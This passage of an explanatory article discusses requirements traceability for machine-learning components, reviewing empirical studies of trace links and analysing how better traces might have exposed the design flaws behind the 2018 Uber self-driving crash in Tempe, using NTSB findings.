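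None of this proves that the shortage of dusk images caused the misses. The camera might handle reflections from wet roads badly in low light. Here the documented pipeline supplies only a likely cause to test, although Bezzecchi and colleagues write that full documentation lets engineers and auditors find the root causes of anomalies. The team would add dusk images, retrain the model and try it on new encounters. If the misses continued, the team would investigate the camera next.

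A team without trace links could still have seen the cluster in the log, collected images of rain at dusk and retrained the detector, and this might have worked. A participant interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues described selecting more data from weak parts of the operational design domain in this way. But the team couldn't have checked what the training set lacked or why the earlier test had passed, or identified other models with the same gap. It also might not have known that the limit of one in 1,000 depended on an assumption about drivers, so it could have left the detector running in the rain during retraining.

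### What studies have measured

The best evidence that trace links help engineers is still an experiment in which 71 people worked 24% faster with links and produced 50% more correct solutions. *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015) reports it in full. Participants worked on real maintenance tasks from two projects that other developers had built. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would reflect problem solving rather than programming skill.

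The 50% figure is relative. If people without links had solved four tasks in ten, for example, people with links would have solved six. The times cover only the tasks, not the work of creating the links and keeping them current, so the experiment shows a benefit but not that it outweighs this work.

*The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) describes a follow-up study by Rempel and Mäder of defects in medium to large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how well the existing links supported a development activity and compared this with the number of defects. The links had a statistically significant effect on the defect rate, but Mäder's summary doesn't give the size of the effect. The study is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment, because nobody assigned the links at random. Careful developers may both maintain better links and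 write better code.

*When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes an investigation of software quality problems at a large telecommunications company, which researchers from the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden carried out with the company. They needed links between requirements and test cases, but the links were missing, and the investigation failed. This is a single case, but neither of the other studies measured this use of links.

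Links in real projects are often bad, even where regulators ask for them. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) cites an analysis of the trace records that medical-device makers submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. All the submissions tried to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all had serious deficiencies. Links were missing, redundant or connected items at the wrong level of detail, which made it very hard to see why individual links existed. According to Rempel, projects often add links as an afterthought, and mistakes in them go unnoticed. A team with links like these can't expect the benefits that Mäder and Egyed measured.

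All of these findings concern conventional software. No comparable experiment or defect study on ML components seems to exist. Researchers could run such an experiment by planting a fault in a detector, for example by training it on almost no dusk images, and asking engineers to find the cause of its errors. Half would get the full trace, and the other half only the model, the data and the service log. Comparing how long each half took to find the fault, and how many engineers in each blamed something else, would show whether trace links help when they end in data.

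### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph with one operator behind the wheel.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) accident report, gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also finds that Uber didn't adequately manage the "anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian correctly and predict her path.

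The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
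| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

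The car was 243 feet (74 metres) away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the system's own braking limits. A correct prediction as late as a little over two seconds before impact would still have given it enough time to stop.

The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, not just to reduce the force of the impact. Because it was too late to prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

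### How far better traces would have helped

Tracing downwards from stakeholder expectations would have had the best chance of exposing the missing consideration for jaywalkers. Uber allowed tests on city roads at up to 45 mph, by day and by night, and people cross such roads away from crosswalks. Tracing would have helped only if someone had written down that the car must not hit a person crossing anywhere on its route. Engineers could then have looked for a path-prediction requirement beneath that expectation and found none.

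Uber's crash record gave little warning. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car struck something in only two, a bent bicycle-lane post and a parked car. A team that judged the system by its rate of collisions with pedestrians would have measured zero.

The one-second delay is a typical derived requirement because it came from the engineers' concern about false alarms, not from a road user's need. Under a rule like EASA's, it would have gone to the safety assessors. They could have asked what protected a pedestrian during that second and found that it was an operator whom the car hadn't alerted.

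They would also have needed to consider the delay together with the limit on how quickly the braking force could build up. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. By a rough calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes, if it had started braking at once with its existing build-up limit of 5 m/s³, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. If it had also had the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, and separate reviews of the two limits could easily have missed this.

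The way the software handled changes of classification would have been harder to catch. The sensors did detect the woman, so the system could have met a requirement to detect obstacles at that distance. Ignoring old positions might have done little harm if the classifications had been stable. The danger came from unstable classifications and ignored positions together, and tracing can expose such a problem only if a requirement covers the two in combination. One practitioner told Habibullah and colleagues that trace links should also lead to driving scenarios. Simulating a person walking a bicycle across a dark road would have tested the whole sequence, from detection to braking.

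Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever the self-driving system was in control. Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. With links from each hazard to its safeguards, engineers could have seen that this decision left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. The NTSB found that disabling Volvo's systems had removed a layer of redundancy and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

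The case for safety then rested heavily on the assumption that the operator would be watching. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash. In a maintained trace, this change would have made the link to that assumption suspect, and the team would have needed evidence that one person could stay attentive. Tracing could not itself have kept the operator attentive, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

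After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also removed the one-second delay and left several of Volvo's safety systems on. When Uber replayed the sensor data through a later version, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, according to the NTSB. This suggests the repairs worked for this crash. The replay is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians, because the engineers already knew the case when they made the changes.

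Even a good trace would have helped only if someone acted on it. According to Fortune, the Uber unit running the tests had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. If an engineer had found that no requirement covered people crossing away from crosswalks, it isn't clear whose job it would have been to stop the tests.
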